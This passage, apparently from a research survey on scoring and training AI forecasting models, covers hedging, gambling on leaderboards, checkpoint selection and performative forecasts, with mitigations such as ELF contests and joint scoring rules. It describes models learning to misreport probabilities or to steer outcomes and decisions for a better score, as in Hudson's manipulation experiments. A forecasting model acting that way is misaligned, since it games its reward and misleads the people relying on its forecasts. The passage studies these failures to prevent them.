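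Partial answers can also correct for recording errors. In the rare-event example, a recorded yes is true only 38% of the time, and a recorded no is false 0.2% of the time. Scoring reports against 38% and 0.2% instead of 100% and 0% makes 2% the best report again. But to calculate the 38%, the developer must already know that such events have a 2% chance of happening, whereas the surrogate score requires only the error rates.

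Appeals can catch any kind of mistake if somebody notices it. People will quickly object to an announcement of a treaty that doesn't exist, but they may never raise one that everyone overlooked, so an appeals process could remove most false yes answers and few false no answers. Appeals also take time. A disputed UMA question that goes to a vote needs another two to four days, which is trivial for a ten-year forecast but not for a model that trains every evening. If the developer updates the model on the first answer and an appeal later reverses it, replaying the question with the corrected answer will only partly undo the damage. The developer could instead hold every answer until the appeal deadline has passed. Holding only the challenged answers would delay some outcomes more than others, which would bring back the tilt with a discounting forecaster.

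## Hedging and gambling across correlated questions

Many forecasting questions depend on the same event. In September 2024, for example, questions about American tariffs, student loans and climate policy in 2025 all depended partly on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who answers ten such questions will probably do either well or badly on most of them, so the total score varies more than it would on ten unrelated questions.

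This does no harm if the scores are simply added up and the forecaster cares only about the expected total. However the outcomes are related,

$$E\Big[\sum_i S(p_i,y_i)\Big] = \sum_i E\big[S(p_i,y_i)\big],$$

and each term on the right depends only on one report and the belief about that one question. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 30% chance should report 30% ten times, even if all ten are really the same event.

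Correlation between questions matters when a forecaster's reward is not a linear function of their total score. This happens, for example, when the forecaster dislikes losing points more than they enjoy gaining them, or when only the highest scorer wins a prize. The forecaster then has a reason to hedge, by softening reports to lose fewer points from one bad outcome, or to gamble, by exaggerating reports to gain more points from one good outcome.

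### How a curved reward links the questions

Suppose the forecaster maximizes the expected value of *U*(*T*), where *T* is the total score and *U* is some smooth increasing curve. The slope *U*′(*T*) is the value of one more point when the total is *T*. At the best set of reports, each report satisfies

$$\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \frac{q_i}{1-q_i}\cdot\frac{E[U'(T)\mid y_i=1]}{E[U'(T)\mid y_i=0]}.$$

The best report is again the tilted one, with each outcome weighted by the value of an extra point if that outcome occurs. That value depends on how all the other questions turn out, so the best report on one question depends on the rest. A cap on the total is an extreme case, since extra points are worth nothing once the cap is reached.

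A standard model of risk aversion shows how much correlation can add to misreporting. Let the forecaster's utility curve be −*e*^(−0.2*T*), so that each point lost makes the next one matter about 22% more. A forecaster with the curve *e*^(0.2*T*) likes risk to the same degree. The table gives both forecasters' best reports under the Brier score when every belief is 30%.

| Forecaster | Ten independent events | One event settles all ten |
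|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 30% | 30% |
| Risk-averse | 31.6% | 39.5% |
| Risk-seeking | 28.2% | 7.2% |

The independent questions don't affect one another under this particular curve, so the first column also shows the best report on a single question. The second column is much further from 30% because the forecaster is in effect answering one question for ten times the points.

Risk aversion can distort even a single report if the payment is large enough. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give the example of an analyst who is paid 100 × (1 − squared error) for predicting whether a project will succeed. If the analyst believes success is 75% likely, an honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will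 prefer that.

### Stakes outside the score

A forecaster may also gain or lose from the event itself. Suppose someone will have $100 if an event happens and $50 if it doesn't, and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. An extra dollar is worth half as much to them if the event happens. If they believe the event has a 30% chance and the score pays only a small amount, their best report is 17.6%. The lower report acts as insurance because it pays more if the event doesn't happen, which is when they have less money.

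Kadane and Winkler discussed this problem in 1988. Experimenters who study beliefs have often responded by keeping payments for forecasts small. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, note that this can't remove the problem entirely. In the example above, small payments don't help at all, because an extra dollar is worth twice as much after a no, regardless of how much the score pays. They may still give people less reason to work out how to hedge.

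Blanco and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people hedge in practice. In the first, players decided whether to trust a partner who could betray them, and guessed how many of the nine other people in the room would cooperate in the partner's role. One group of 30 was paid for both the decision and the guess, so these players could trust their partner and insure themselves with a pessimistic guess. Another 30 were paid for only one of the two, chosen at random, at double the rate.

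The results showed no sign of hedging. In the group that could hedge, 16 people trusted their partner, and they guessed on average that 6.13 of the others would cooperate. In the other group, 17 people trusted their partner, and their average guess was 6.18. But hedging was hard to spot in this game and would have reduced the risk only slightly.

The second experiment made hedging much easier. Two players each chose X or Y. If they chose differently, the one who chose X earned 16 points and the other earned 14. If they chose the same, neither earned points for the choice. Each also guessed the other's choice and could earn up to 15 points for a confident correct guess. A player who chose X and guessed X with full confidence was guaranteed at least 15 points, while one who chose X and guessed Y with full confidence earned either 31 or nothing.

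| | Paid for both tasks | Paid for one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 40 | 74 |
| Made choices that fit a full hedge | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Described the hedge afterwards | 37.5% | 2.7% |

The difference in choices is borderline significant (*p* = 0.058), but the difference in explanations is far too large to be chance. Some players understood the hedge but didn't use it, because they expected everyone else to choose X and so chose Y. An opportunity to hedge can therefore change both players' reports and the beliefs that an experimenter is trying to measure.

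Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem mainly when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive strong. To make hedging easier to detect, their second experiment used a linear payment for guesses, which isn't proper. Its figures show that people can hedge, but don't estimate how far reports move under the Brier score. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, studied proper scores, combining theory for all risk-averse forecasters with an experiment. They varied the size of the payments, whether people had a financial stake in the event, and whether they could hedge with another action. They report "complex distortions of reported beliefs".

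A forecaster's stake in an outcome can be non-monetary. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that Democrats and Republicans regularly give very different probabilities for the same election result. Their reports alone can't show whether they really disagree or are accepting a slightly lower score to cheer for their side.

### What could act as a stake in training

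Training programs like those described so far maximize expected reward, so adding a term to the score doesn't change which report is best, as long as the report doesn't influence that term. For example, a model that also receives a bonus whenever the event happens should still report honestly.

The other term matters if the program does more than add it to the score. For example, an agent might both make forecasts and trade on a prediction market, and the program might compress large total rewards to keep training stable. If the agent holds contracts that pay out on a yes, and the compression halves the value of an extra point after that gain, the best report for a 30% belief is about 17.6%, just as for the person with $100 or $50.

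Multiplying terms has a similar effect. Suppose users rate an answer after the event, and the program multiplies the rating by one minus the squared error. If pleased users give 0.8 after a yes and disappointed users give 0.4 after a no, the score after a yes counts double, and the best report for a model that believes 30% rises to 46%. Rewarding a model for beating a reference forecast is even worse. If the market price is 60% and the model believes 55%, an honest report beats the market only if the answer is no, which has a 45% chance. A report of 61% beats the market if the answer is yes, which has a 55% chance.

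GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another possible source if one episode contains several questions, because the program then divides by the spread of the total scores, which depends on the joint outcome. The GRPO experiments described earlier scored one question at a time, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

### Winning a contest

In a contest with a single prize, the reward rises very sharply at the winning score, because an extra point matters only if it changes who comes first. Suppose three entrants answer ten questions, each with a true probability of 60%, and the highest total Brier score wins. Two entrants honestly report 60% on every question. If the third does the same, all three tie and each has a one-in-three chance of winning the draw.

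The third entrant could instead report 100% on every question. If one common cause settles all ten, this strategy wins whenever the answer is yes, which has a 60% chance. If the questions are independent, the entrant needs at least nine yes answers to win outright, which happens about 5% of the time. Exactly eight yes answers produce another three-way tie, and counting a one-third share of those ties raises the entrant's chance of winning to about 9%.

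Exaggerating loses the entrant an expected 1.6 points in both cases. The standard deviation of the entrant's lead over the honest rivals is 3.9 points with a common cause and 1.2 without one, so correlation more than triples this spread.

Honesty isn't optimal even when the questions are independent. If the entrant knows that both rivals will report exactly 60%, they can change a single answer to 61% and win whenever the event happens, again 60% of the time. This barely lowers their expected score. Real entrants rarely know their rivals' forecasts so precisely, and with many rivals somebody usually gets lucky. They need a larger lead to be safe, and correlated bets can help them get it.

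*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and faces one rival who reports 90%. Reporting 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster believes has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 90% wins if the event happens, which raises the chance of winning to 80%. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) describes a forecaster who believes the chance is 50%, faces reports of 10% and 90%, and can never win by reporting honestly.

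Entrants do use such strategies. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. He said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that Metaculus tournaments with prizes for the top few places also reward distorted probabilities and discourage people from sharing information.

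A strong forecaster may have the opposite incentive. Suppose the leader is 0.2 points ahead with one question left, believes the answer is yes with 90% probability, and expects the only close rival to report 60%. If the leader reports 90% and the answer is no, the leader's penalty is 0.81 points and the rival's is 0.36, so the leader loses the lead. Any report between 60% and about 74% keeps the leader in front whether the answer is yes or no. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) analyses this kind of hedging and finds that, contrary to a common belief, adding more events doesn't eliminate it.

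### Leaderboards and checkpoints

AI developers compare forecasting models on leaderboards, where the model with the highest average score gets the most attention. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could reach the top by treating one important event as certain. In their election example, an honest forecaster would estimate each question's probability under a Republican victory and under a Democratic one, then average the two. A gambler would pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won.

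In one example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, and forecasters must predict many flips of the second coin. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and the honest one says 50%. The honest forecaster has the best expected log score before the hidden toss, but once that coin has landed, one of the others has a higher expected score. The honest forecaster comes first about 14% of the time with ten flips and only about 4% with 100. Adding questions hurts the honest forecaster here because more flips make it clearer which of the other two guessed the hidden toss correctly.

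Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They are unsure whether current language models gamble in this way, since the models often contradict themselves across related questions. A leaderboard can reward even unintentional gambles, because when developers submit many models with different biases, the top place tends to go to one whose bias happened to match events.

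The same thing can happen within one developer's training run. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various stages and often keep the one that scores best on a set of validation questions. Suppose three checkpoints report 30%, 60% and 90% for events whose true probability is 60%.

| Validation questions | Chance of keeping the 60% checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Ten, all settled by one event | 0% |
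| Ten independent | 67% |
| 100 independent | over 99% |

With one shared event, the developer keeps the 90% checkpoint after a yes and the 30% checkpoint after a no. After a yes, the 90% checkpoint would have an impressive Brier score of −0.01, but on new events with the same 60% chance it would average −0.33, compared with −0.24 for the discarded 60% checkpoint.

This effect is calculated, and none of the training studies discussed so far measures how often it happens. Their validation questions covered many topics, which should reduce the risk. The risk is greatest for long-range questions, because few of them have resolved and those few may depend on the same war, recession or election.

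Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods. The forecast dates must change as well as the resolution dates, so that the result of a given election is still unknown in only one of the periods. In the coin example with three long periods, someone who always bets on heads finishes ahead of the honest forecaster only if all three hidden tosses are heads, a one-in-eight chance. Using several periods protects a comparison between a few models, but if eight models happen to bet on a different one of the eight possible sequences each, one of them will still come first.

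### Paying for one question at random

An experimenter can prevent hedging between tasks by paying for only one of them, drawn at random after the forecaster has answered. The forecaster can then no longer use a gain on one task to offset a loss on another, so the correlation between them no longer affects the forecaster's incentives. In the second experiment by Blanco and colleagues, this roughly halved the share of choices that looked like hedging. Of the 13 people who made such choices when both tasks paid, 11 described the hedge afterwards, compared with none of the 12 who made them in the other groups.

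A few people in those groups still made both choices "safe" to guarantee that they would be right in one of the two tasks and have exactly a 50% chance of a payment. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people disliked not knowing their chances, which is different from disliking risk.

A random draw doesn't remove the effect of risk aversion on the chosen question. In the earlier table, the risk-averse forecaster would report 31.6% if only one of the ten questions counted, at the ordinary rate. If the developer multiplied the payment by ten to keep the average incentive unchanged, the forecaster's best report would be 39.5%, even for independent questions. The draw also doesn't remove the influence of a stake the developer doesn't control, such as shares the forecaster already owns.

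A training program that adds the scores does not need to draw questions at random to decide which ones count. Counting only one question in ten would leave the best reports unchanged and make the updates noisier.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Another method, the binarized score, rewards forecasters with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the Brier version, a forecaster wins with probability 1 − (*p* − *y*)², so one who believes 30% and reports it has a 79% chance of winning on average. Because the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

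With many questions, the developer should offer a single prize and set the chance of winning it to the average of the chances earned on each question. If each question had its own prize, the total winnings could vary with the number of prizes won, and a risk-averse forecaster would again care about how the outcomes are correlated.

The method is incentive-compatible in theory but works less well in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that telling people about the incentives under a binarized score made their reports less honest. The errors tended towards the middle of the scale, much like those the method is meant to prevent.

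Lottery payments don't remove outside stakes either, because the prize may be worth more after one outcome than another. Tsakas proposes testing for this with one extra choice. After a Democrat forecasts an election under a binarized score, the experimenter offers a choice between two coin tosses. One gives either both a prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The other gives either the prize or the donation, but not both.

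The donation makes a Democratic victory slightly more likely. If the forecaster values the prize more after a victory, the prize and the donation are worth more together, so the forecaster prefers the first toss. Valuing the prize more after a victory would also have pushed the reported probability of victory too high. Choosing the second toss indicates that the report was too low, and indifference indicates that it was honest. The test shows the direction of the error but not its size, and it requires an action that everyone agrees will change the odds.

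### An honest contest

Witkowski and colleagues apply the lottery idea to contests. They prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best, so their winner is partly a matter of chance. For one question and *n* entrants, their mechanism, called ELF, gives entrant *i* the prize with probability

$$\frac1n + \frac1n\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big),$$

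where *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error. The entrant can't change the other scores, so the best strategy is to maximize the expected value of their own. With several questions, the mechanism averages these probabilities, which is the same as holding the lottery on one question drawn at random.

In the contest with three entrants, reporting 100% on all ten questions now wins 28% of the time, compared with 33% for honest reporting. These chances are the same whether or not the questions share a cause, because the formula is linear in the scores. ELF therefore stays incentive-compatible under any correlation.

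The mechanism's drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. No entrant can have more than twice the average chance of winning, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. The mechanism also needs a bounded score, which rules out the ordinary log score. For one question and two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no other mechanism in a broad class of contests that reward honest reporting is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

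Their second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. But honesty is optimal only if the entrants believe that the outcome of one question gives no information about the others. If a single cause determines every outcome, the entrant who reports 100% has an advantage in every lottery when the answer is yes. With enough questions, that entrant's chance of winning approaches 60% again.

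A developer could hold one lottery for each group of related questions, using the average score within the group. The proof for I-ELF should still apply if the groups are independent, although a pandemic or a change of government can link questions that looked unrelated. Witkowski and colleagues also show that no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster if all the questions are copies of one event, because the extra questions provide no new information.

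### Adjusting the score for risk aversion

If the developer knows how a forecaster values money, a different payment can cancel the distortion. For a forecaster with the exponential curve used earlier, with risk aversion *θ* in place of 0.2, one such payment is

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\big(1+(p-y)^2\big).$$

Putting this into the forecaster's curve gives −1 − (*p* − *y*)², which is the Brier score minus one, so honesty is optimal again. Liu and Saona characterize all the payments that make honesty optimal for this kind of forecaster and derive the ones that give the strongest incentive to do costly research.

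The adjustment fails if the developer is wrong about the forecaster's attitude to risk. Under this payment, a risk-neutral forecaster with a 30% belief would report about 22%. Liu and Saona also study payments that keep honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from some special treatment of reports of complete certainty, these payments can do little more than reward the forecaster for naming the more likely outcome, like the proper but not strictly proper rule in the first section.

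When questions are correlated, the developer must add up the squared errors before adjusting them, then apply the logarithm to one plus the sum. This makes the forecaster's value linear in the total Brier score. Adjusting each question separately and adding the payments would leave the forecaster with a reason to hedge between questions.

A limited budget can make a risk-neutral forecaster act as if they were risk-averse. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, study traders who move a market's forecast and must be able to cover their largest possible loss. With one yes-or-no question, a trader with too little money moves the price as far towards their belief as their budget allows. With two such questions, no smooth scoring rule guarantees that the combined forecast moves straight towards the trader's beliefs, even if everyone knows that the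 events are independent. Fortnow and Sami propose having traders deposit and declare their budgets, then scaling the payments to those budgets.

### Joint forecasts

Separate probabilities don't show how the forecaster thinks the questions are related. Two events with a 60% chance each might always happen together or might be independent. A developer can ask for the probability of every combination and apply a strictly proper score to the full list. If the events always coincide, a forecaster who knows this has an expected log score of −0.67, while one who assumes independence gets −1.35. Adding up the scores for the two separate forecasts would give both forecasters the same expected total.

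Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many to ask about separately. If the questions share an obvious cause, the developer can ask for 21 numbers instead: the probability of that cause, and two forecasts for each question, one assuming the cause occurs and one assuming it doesn't. The developer then scores the forecast for the cause and only those conditional forecasts whose assumption turned out to be true. Whether a conditional forecast is scored depends on the cause and not on the answer to its own question, so honest reporting remains optimal.

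This format suits leaderboards because a model's election forecast affects its score once instead of ten times. Joint scores don't stop a contestant from gambling or a risk-averse person from hedging, but a contestant who exaggerates one candidate's chance of winning does so in a single visible number. If the conditional forecasts are sound, a reader can replace that number with a better estimate and recalculate the forecasts that depend on it.

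### Consistency checks

A developer can also check related forecasts against one another before anything resolves. For a policy *B* that depends on an election result *A*, the reports should satisfy

$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B\mid A) + \big(1-P(A)\big)\,P(B\mid \text{not }A).$$

Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of going ahead if the first candidate wins and 20% if the second does, and the candidates are equally likely to win. The honest forecast for the policy is 50%. A model that reports 80% for the policy and 50% for the first candidate fails the consistency check. A model that reports 80% for the policy and 100% for the first candidate passes, even though it has bet everything on that candidate. To pass, a model that gambles on the policy has to reveal the bet in its election forecast, but the check doesn't remove any advantage it gains from betting.

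Developers could add a penalty for inconsistency to the reward. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would incur no penalty by reporting them, so an otherwise proper score would remain proper. A language model whose probabilities contradict one another would have to change some of them to avoid the penalty, but the penalty doesn't show which are wrong. The model could reduce it by correcting the 80% or by exaggerating the 50%, and only scores from resolved questions would favour the correction.

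## Forecasts that affect the outcome or later rewards

The fifth condition for honesty was that the report changes neither the outcome nor the forecaster's later rewards. A long wait makes both kinds of change more likely. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will probably fail by tonight, few customers have time to react. With a deadline a year away, customers can withdraw their savings, regulators can step in, and the forecaster will probably have to report again.

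Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the event it is about. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes how donors, journalists and politicians respond to a public price, which can make the favoured outcome more likely. But if a high price makes a candidate look certain to win, supporters may stay at home, which lowers the candidate's chances.

Forecasters can limit their influence on the outcome by forecasting only a short time ahead, though this doesn't help with a ten-year question. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered cases and deaths one and two weeks ahead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that new public health measures were unlikely to change those numbers much in that time.

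### Why an accurate report can score worse

Suppose an event has a 20% chance if the forecaster reports 0%, and each percentage point added to the report raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points, so a report of *p* makes the chance *c* = 0.2 + 0.4*p*. A report of one third is self-confirming, because publishing it makes the chance one third. It is also the only honest report, since after any other report the forecaster would believe the chance differs from the one it reported.

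The expected Brier score is

$$-(p-c)^2 - c(1-c) = -0.2 - 0.2p^2,$$

which is highest at *p* = 0. The best report is therefore 0%, after which the event still happens 20% of the time.

| Report | Chance after the report | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | −0.200 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | −0.222 |
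| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | −0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.240 | −0.400 |

A forecaster normally can't change how unpredictable the event is, so only accuracy matters. Here, a low report makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the inaccuracy reduces it. Under the log score, 0% is never the best report, because the penalty would be infinite if the event happened. The best report is still only about 18%, though, and the event then happens 27% of the time.

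In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) derives a formula for the best report under the Brier score when the event's chance moves towards the forecast. The table applies this formula to events whose self-confirming report is always one third.

| Rise in the chance per point of report | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 33.3% | 31.3% | 27.8% | 20.8% | 0% |
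| Chance after the best report | 33.3% | 33.1% | 32.2% | 29.6% | 20.0% |

The distortion in a forecaster's best report grows much faster than the forecast's influence on the outcome. If people have only a week to act on the forecast, its influence may be slight and the best report almost honest. If they have several years, the best report could be far from what the forecaster believes.

When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the best report moves in the opposite direction. Suppose the chance is 46.7% minus 0.4 times the report, so one third is again self-confirming. The best report is now 37%, which lowers the event's chance to 32%.

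Chan also considers audits that penalize the forecaster for misreporting. In the first example, an expected penalty of five times the squared distance from one third would raise the best report from 0% to 32%. But the auditor would have to know roughly what the right report was, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### How large the gap can be

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the example is typical. Under every strictly proper score, another report can score better than the self-confirming one, even when only one self-confirming report exists. If the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the best-scoring report is almost never self-confirming, except possibly at 0% or 100%.

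Their bound on the error has a simple form for yes-or-no questions. Let *c*(*p*) be the event's chance after report *p*, and *G* the convex curve behind the score. If the best report is neither 0% nor 100%, it satisfies

$$c(p)-p = -\,c'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The gap between the report and the event's chance therefore depends on how strongly the report moves the chance and on the ratio of *G*'s slope to its curvature. For the Brier score, the gap is at most half the influence. With an influence of 0.4, the report is at most 20 percentage points from the event's chance and 33 points from the self-confirming report, and the first example reaches both limits.

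A small gap between the report and the resulting probability doesn't mean that the forecaster has behaved well. Suppose the influence is 0.9 and the self-confirming report is still one third. The best Brier report is then 0%, which leaves the event with a 3.3% chance. The forecast looks accurate because issuing it removed most of the risk it was supposed to measure.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, where the forecast had a randomly chosen linear influence on the chances of each outcome. Over 948 cases, the best list of five probabilities was an average straight-line distance of 0.100 from the resulting chances and 0.152 from the self-confirming list. The simulated relationships were invented, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts affect events.

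### Scores that shrink the gap

For a yes-or-no question, the developer can make the gap as small as they like by choosing a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential curves. With *G*(*p*) = *e*^(40*p*), the best report in the first example is 35%, and the event's chance is then 34%.

However, this curve penalizes errors far more at some probabilities than at others. A small error near 67% lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much as one of the same size near 50%, so a model trained on it might learn almost nothing about the middle of the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a similarly tight guarantee has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

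Even an accurate forecaster may be able to choose between outcomes. In one of their examples, a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, which is better than the score for 60% because the outcome is more predictable. A scoring rule based on a steep exponential curve would give the best expected score to a report close to 90%, which makes the run likely. A rule based on the curve's mirror image, *e*^(−40*p*), would give it to a report close to 10%.

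Training can avoid rewarding influence if it treats past outcomes as fixed. Suppose a developer publishes reports of 0% on many events like the first example, and 20% of them happen. If the developer then replays those questions with the recorded outcomes, the best report is 20%. Publishing 20% raises the frequency to 28%, and repeating the process gives 31% and then 32%, approaching one third. No report earns anything for changing the outcome, because the program scores each report against an outcome that was already recorded.

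This procedure produces honest reports but not necessarily good outcomes. In the bank example, reports that start below 60% drift down to 10% and those that start above 60% drift up to 90%, so the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

### When somebody acts on the forecast

A forecast often influences events because a decision maker relies on it. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and a government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast lets it happen, so no single forecast can be correct. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts: 100% without distancing and 0% with it.

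But conditional forecasts let the forecaster steer the decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success. Product A's true chance is 50% and product B's is 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the company launches A, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and the true 25% for B, the company launches B, and the expected score rises to −0.19. The false forecast for A is never scored because the company doesn't launch A.

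One remedy is to give the forecaster a share in the decision maker's success. The company could pay one point if the product succeeds, plus 0.2 times one minus the squared error. An honest forecaster then earns 0.65 points on average, while one who steers the company to B earns 0.41. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the accuracy payment is small enough compared with the difference in value between the options. If the company used a multiplier of five instead of 0.2, steering would again earn more than honesty. The decision maker also has to put a number on what it wants, which is harder for a government choosing a climate policy than for a company counting sales.

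The company could instead choose at random, launching the better-looking product 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divide the score for the launched product by the probability of launching it. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of the expected scores for both products, regardless of which looks better, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the company must sometimes launch a product it expects to fail.

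A score can also leave out the reward for predictability. Boeken and colleagues do this by using several independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. With two outcomes, *y*₁ and *y*₂, their penalty becomes (*y*₁ − *p*)(*y*₂ − *p*), the product of the two errors. Its expected value is (*c* − *p*)², which penalizes only inaccuracy. In the first example, the best report is then one third. This could work for a forecast sent to many similar towns, but not for a war or an election, which happens only once.

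A forecaster may also have a personal stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 30%, and the forecaster values the hall's rental at 0.01 Brier points. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is between 20% and 30% then gains by reporting 30%.

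The mayor can cancel this incentive by deducting 0.01 points whenever she rents the hall. If she underestimates the forecaster's stake by 0.0025 points, the forecaster still gains by misreporting beliefs within five percentage points of the threshold. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and suggests using a score that penalizes errors most heavily near the thresholds where the decision changes.

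### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has two or more forecasters compete for accuracy. Each one's reward is its own proper score minus the average score of the others:

$$R_i = S(p_i,y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S(p_j,y).$$

The forecasters' rewards always add up to zero. If one forecaster makes the outcome easier to predict, its rivals' scores improve too, so that forecaster gains no advantage.

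In the product example, suppose the company uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each product. Two honest forecasters each earn zero. If only one forecaster says 20% for product A, the company still launches A, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.09 points to the honest one. If both say 20%, neither has a reason to keep lying, because either can switch to 50%, which gets A launched and wins that forecaster 0.09 points.

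The same idea works in the first example if the event's chance depends on the average of two reports. The penalty for unpredictability is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels out. Each then does best to report one third, whatever the other reports.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports, the best action is chosen and the forecasts for it are honest. He also proves that no other kind of symmetric score, one that treats all outcomes and forecasters alike, can achieve this. The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters know different things. Two copies of a language model may also make the same mistake, and then both get a reward of zero and have no reason to correct it.

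Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. A simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action, usually one with a high expected value. The training program adjusted the forecasts to improve the log score, even when the improvement came from changing the decision.

Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum rewards, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two differing forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for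 influence.

These experiments show that networks can learn to manipulate if the program rewards it directly, and that competition can prevent this. They don't show how often ordinary training would produce manipulation. Hudson suggests several ways it might, including selection between models. For example, a developer who keeps whichever model has the best live scores may end up with one whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable, whether or not the model predicts a reward for this.

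### Forecasts that change the date of resolution

A report can also affect when a question resolves. In their analysis of discounting, Hoga and Lehmann treat the resolution date as outside the forecaster's control. If the forecaster can influence it, the sign of the score matters.

A forecaster who discounts future scores would rather lose points later. Under the Brier score with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, waiting another year changes an expected score of −0.21 to −0.189. If the developer adds one to every score, the same forecast has an expected score of 0.79, and waiting another year reduces it to 0.711. Adding a constant is harmless when the resolution date is fixed, but here it makes the forecaster prefer that the question resolve sooner.

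Suppose a regulator will rule on a drug at the end of year one or year two, and approval has a 30% chance whatever the forecaster says. An optimistic forecast speeds up the ruling, so that the chance of a ruling in year one equals the report. The discounted reward is then

$$(0.81+0.09p)\big(a-0.21-(p-0.3)^2\big),$$

where *a* is the constant that the developer adds to the score. If *a* is zero, the best report is about 29%, because a lower forecast postpones the penalty. If *a* is one, it is about 34%, because a higher forecast brings the reward forward.

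These shifts are small, but an agent that can do more than report could have a larger effect. If it could challenge rulings, it would have a reason to keep disputes open when scores are negative and to settle them early, even wrongly, when scores are positive. The developer can remove this incentive by awarding the score on a date set in advance or by not discounting it.

### Holding back until the next report

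A question that takes a long time to resolve usually gives forecasters several chances to report. Suppose a prediction market pays forecasters for how much each report improves on the previous one, as in the self-resolving markets described earlier, but measures the improvement against the real outcome. A forecaster who reports only once does best by reporting honestly, but one who expects to report again has to consider how others will use the information her first report reveals before then.

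Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and Alice and Bob each have an independent clue that is right 90% of the time. Alice can report in the first year, Bob reports in the second, and Alice then reports again. Each report is paid according to how much it improves on the previous forecast's Brier score. Alice earns 0.012 on average if she reports honestly at once, and 0.019 if she says nothing until Bob has reported. One clue that the event will happen could easily be a false alarm, but two together make the event 81% likely, so Alice's clue improves the forecast more, on average, once Bob's is public.

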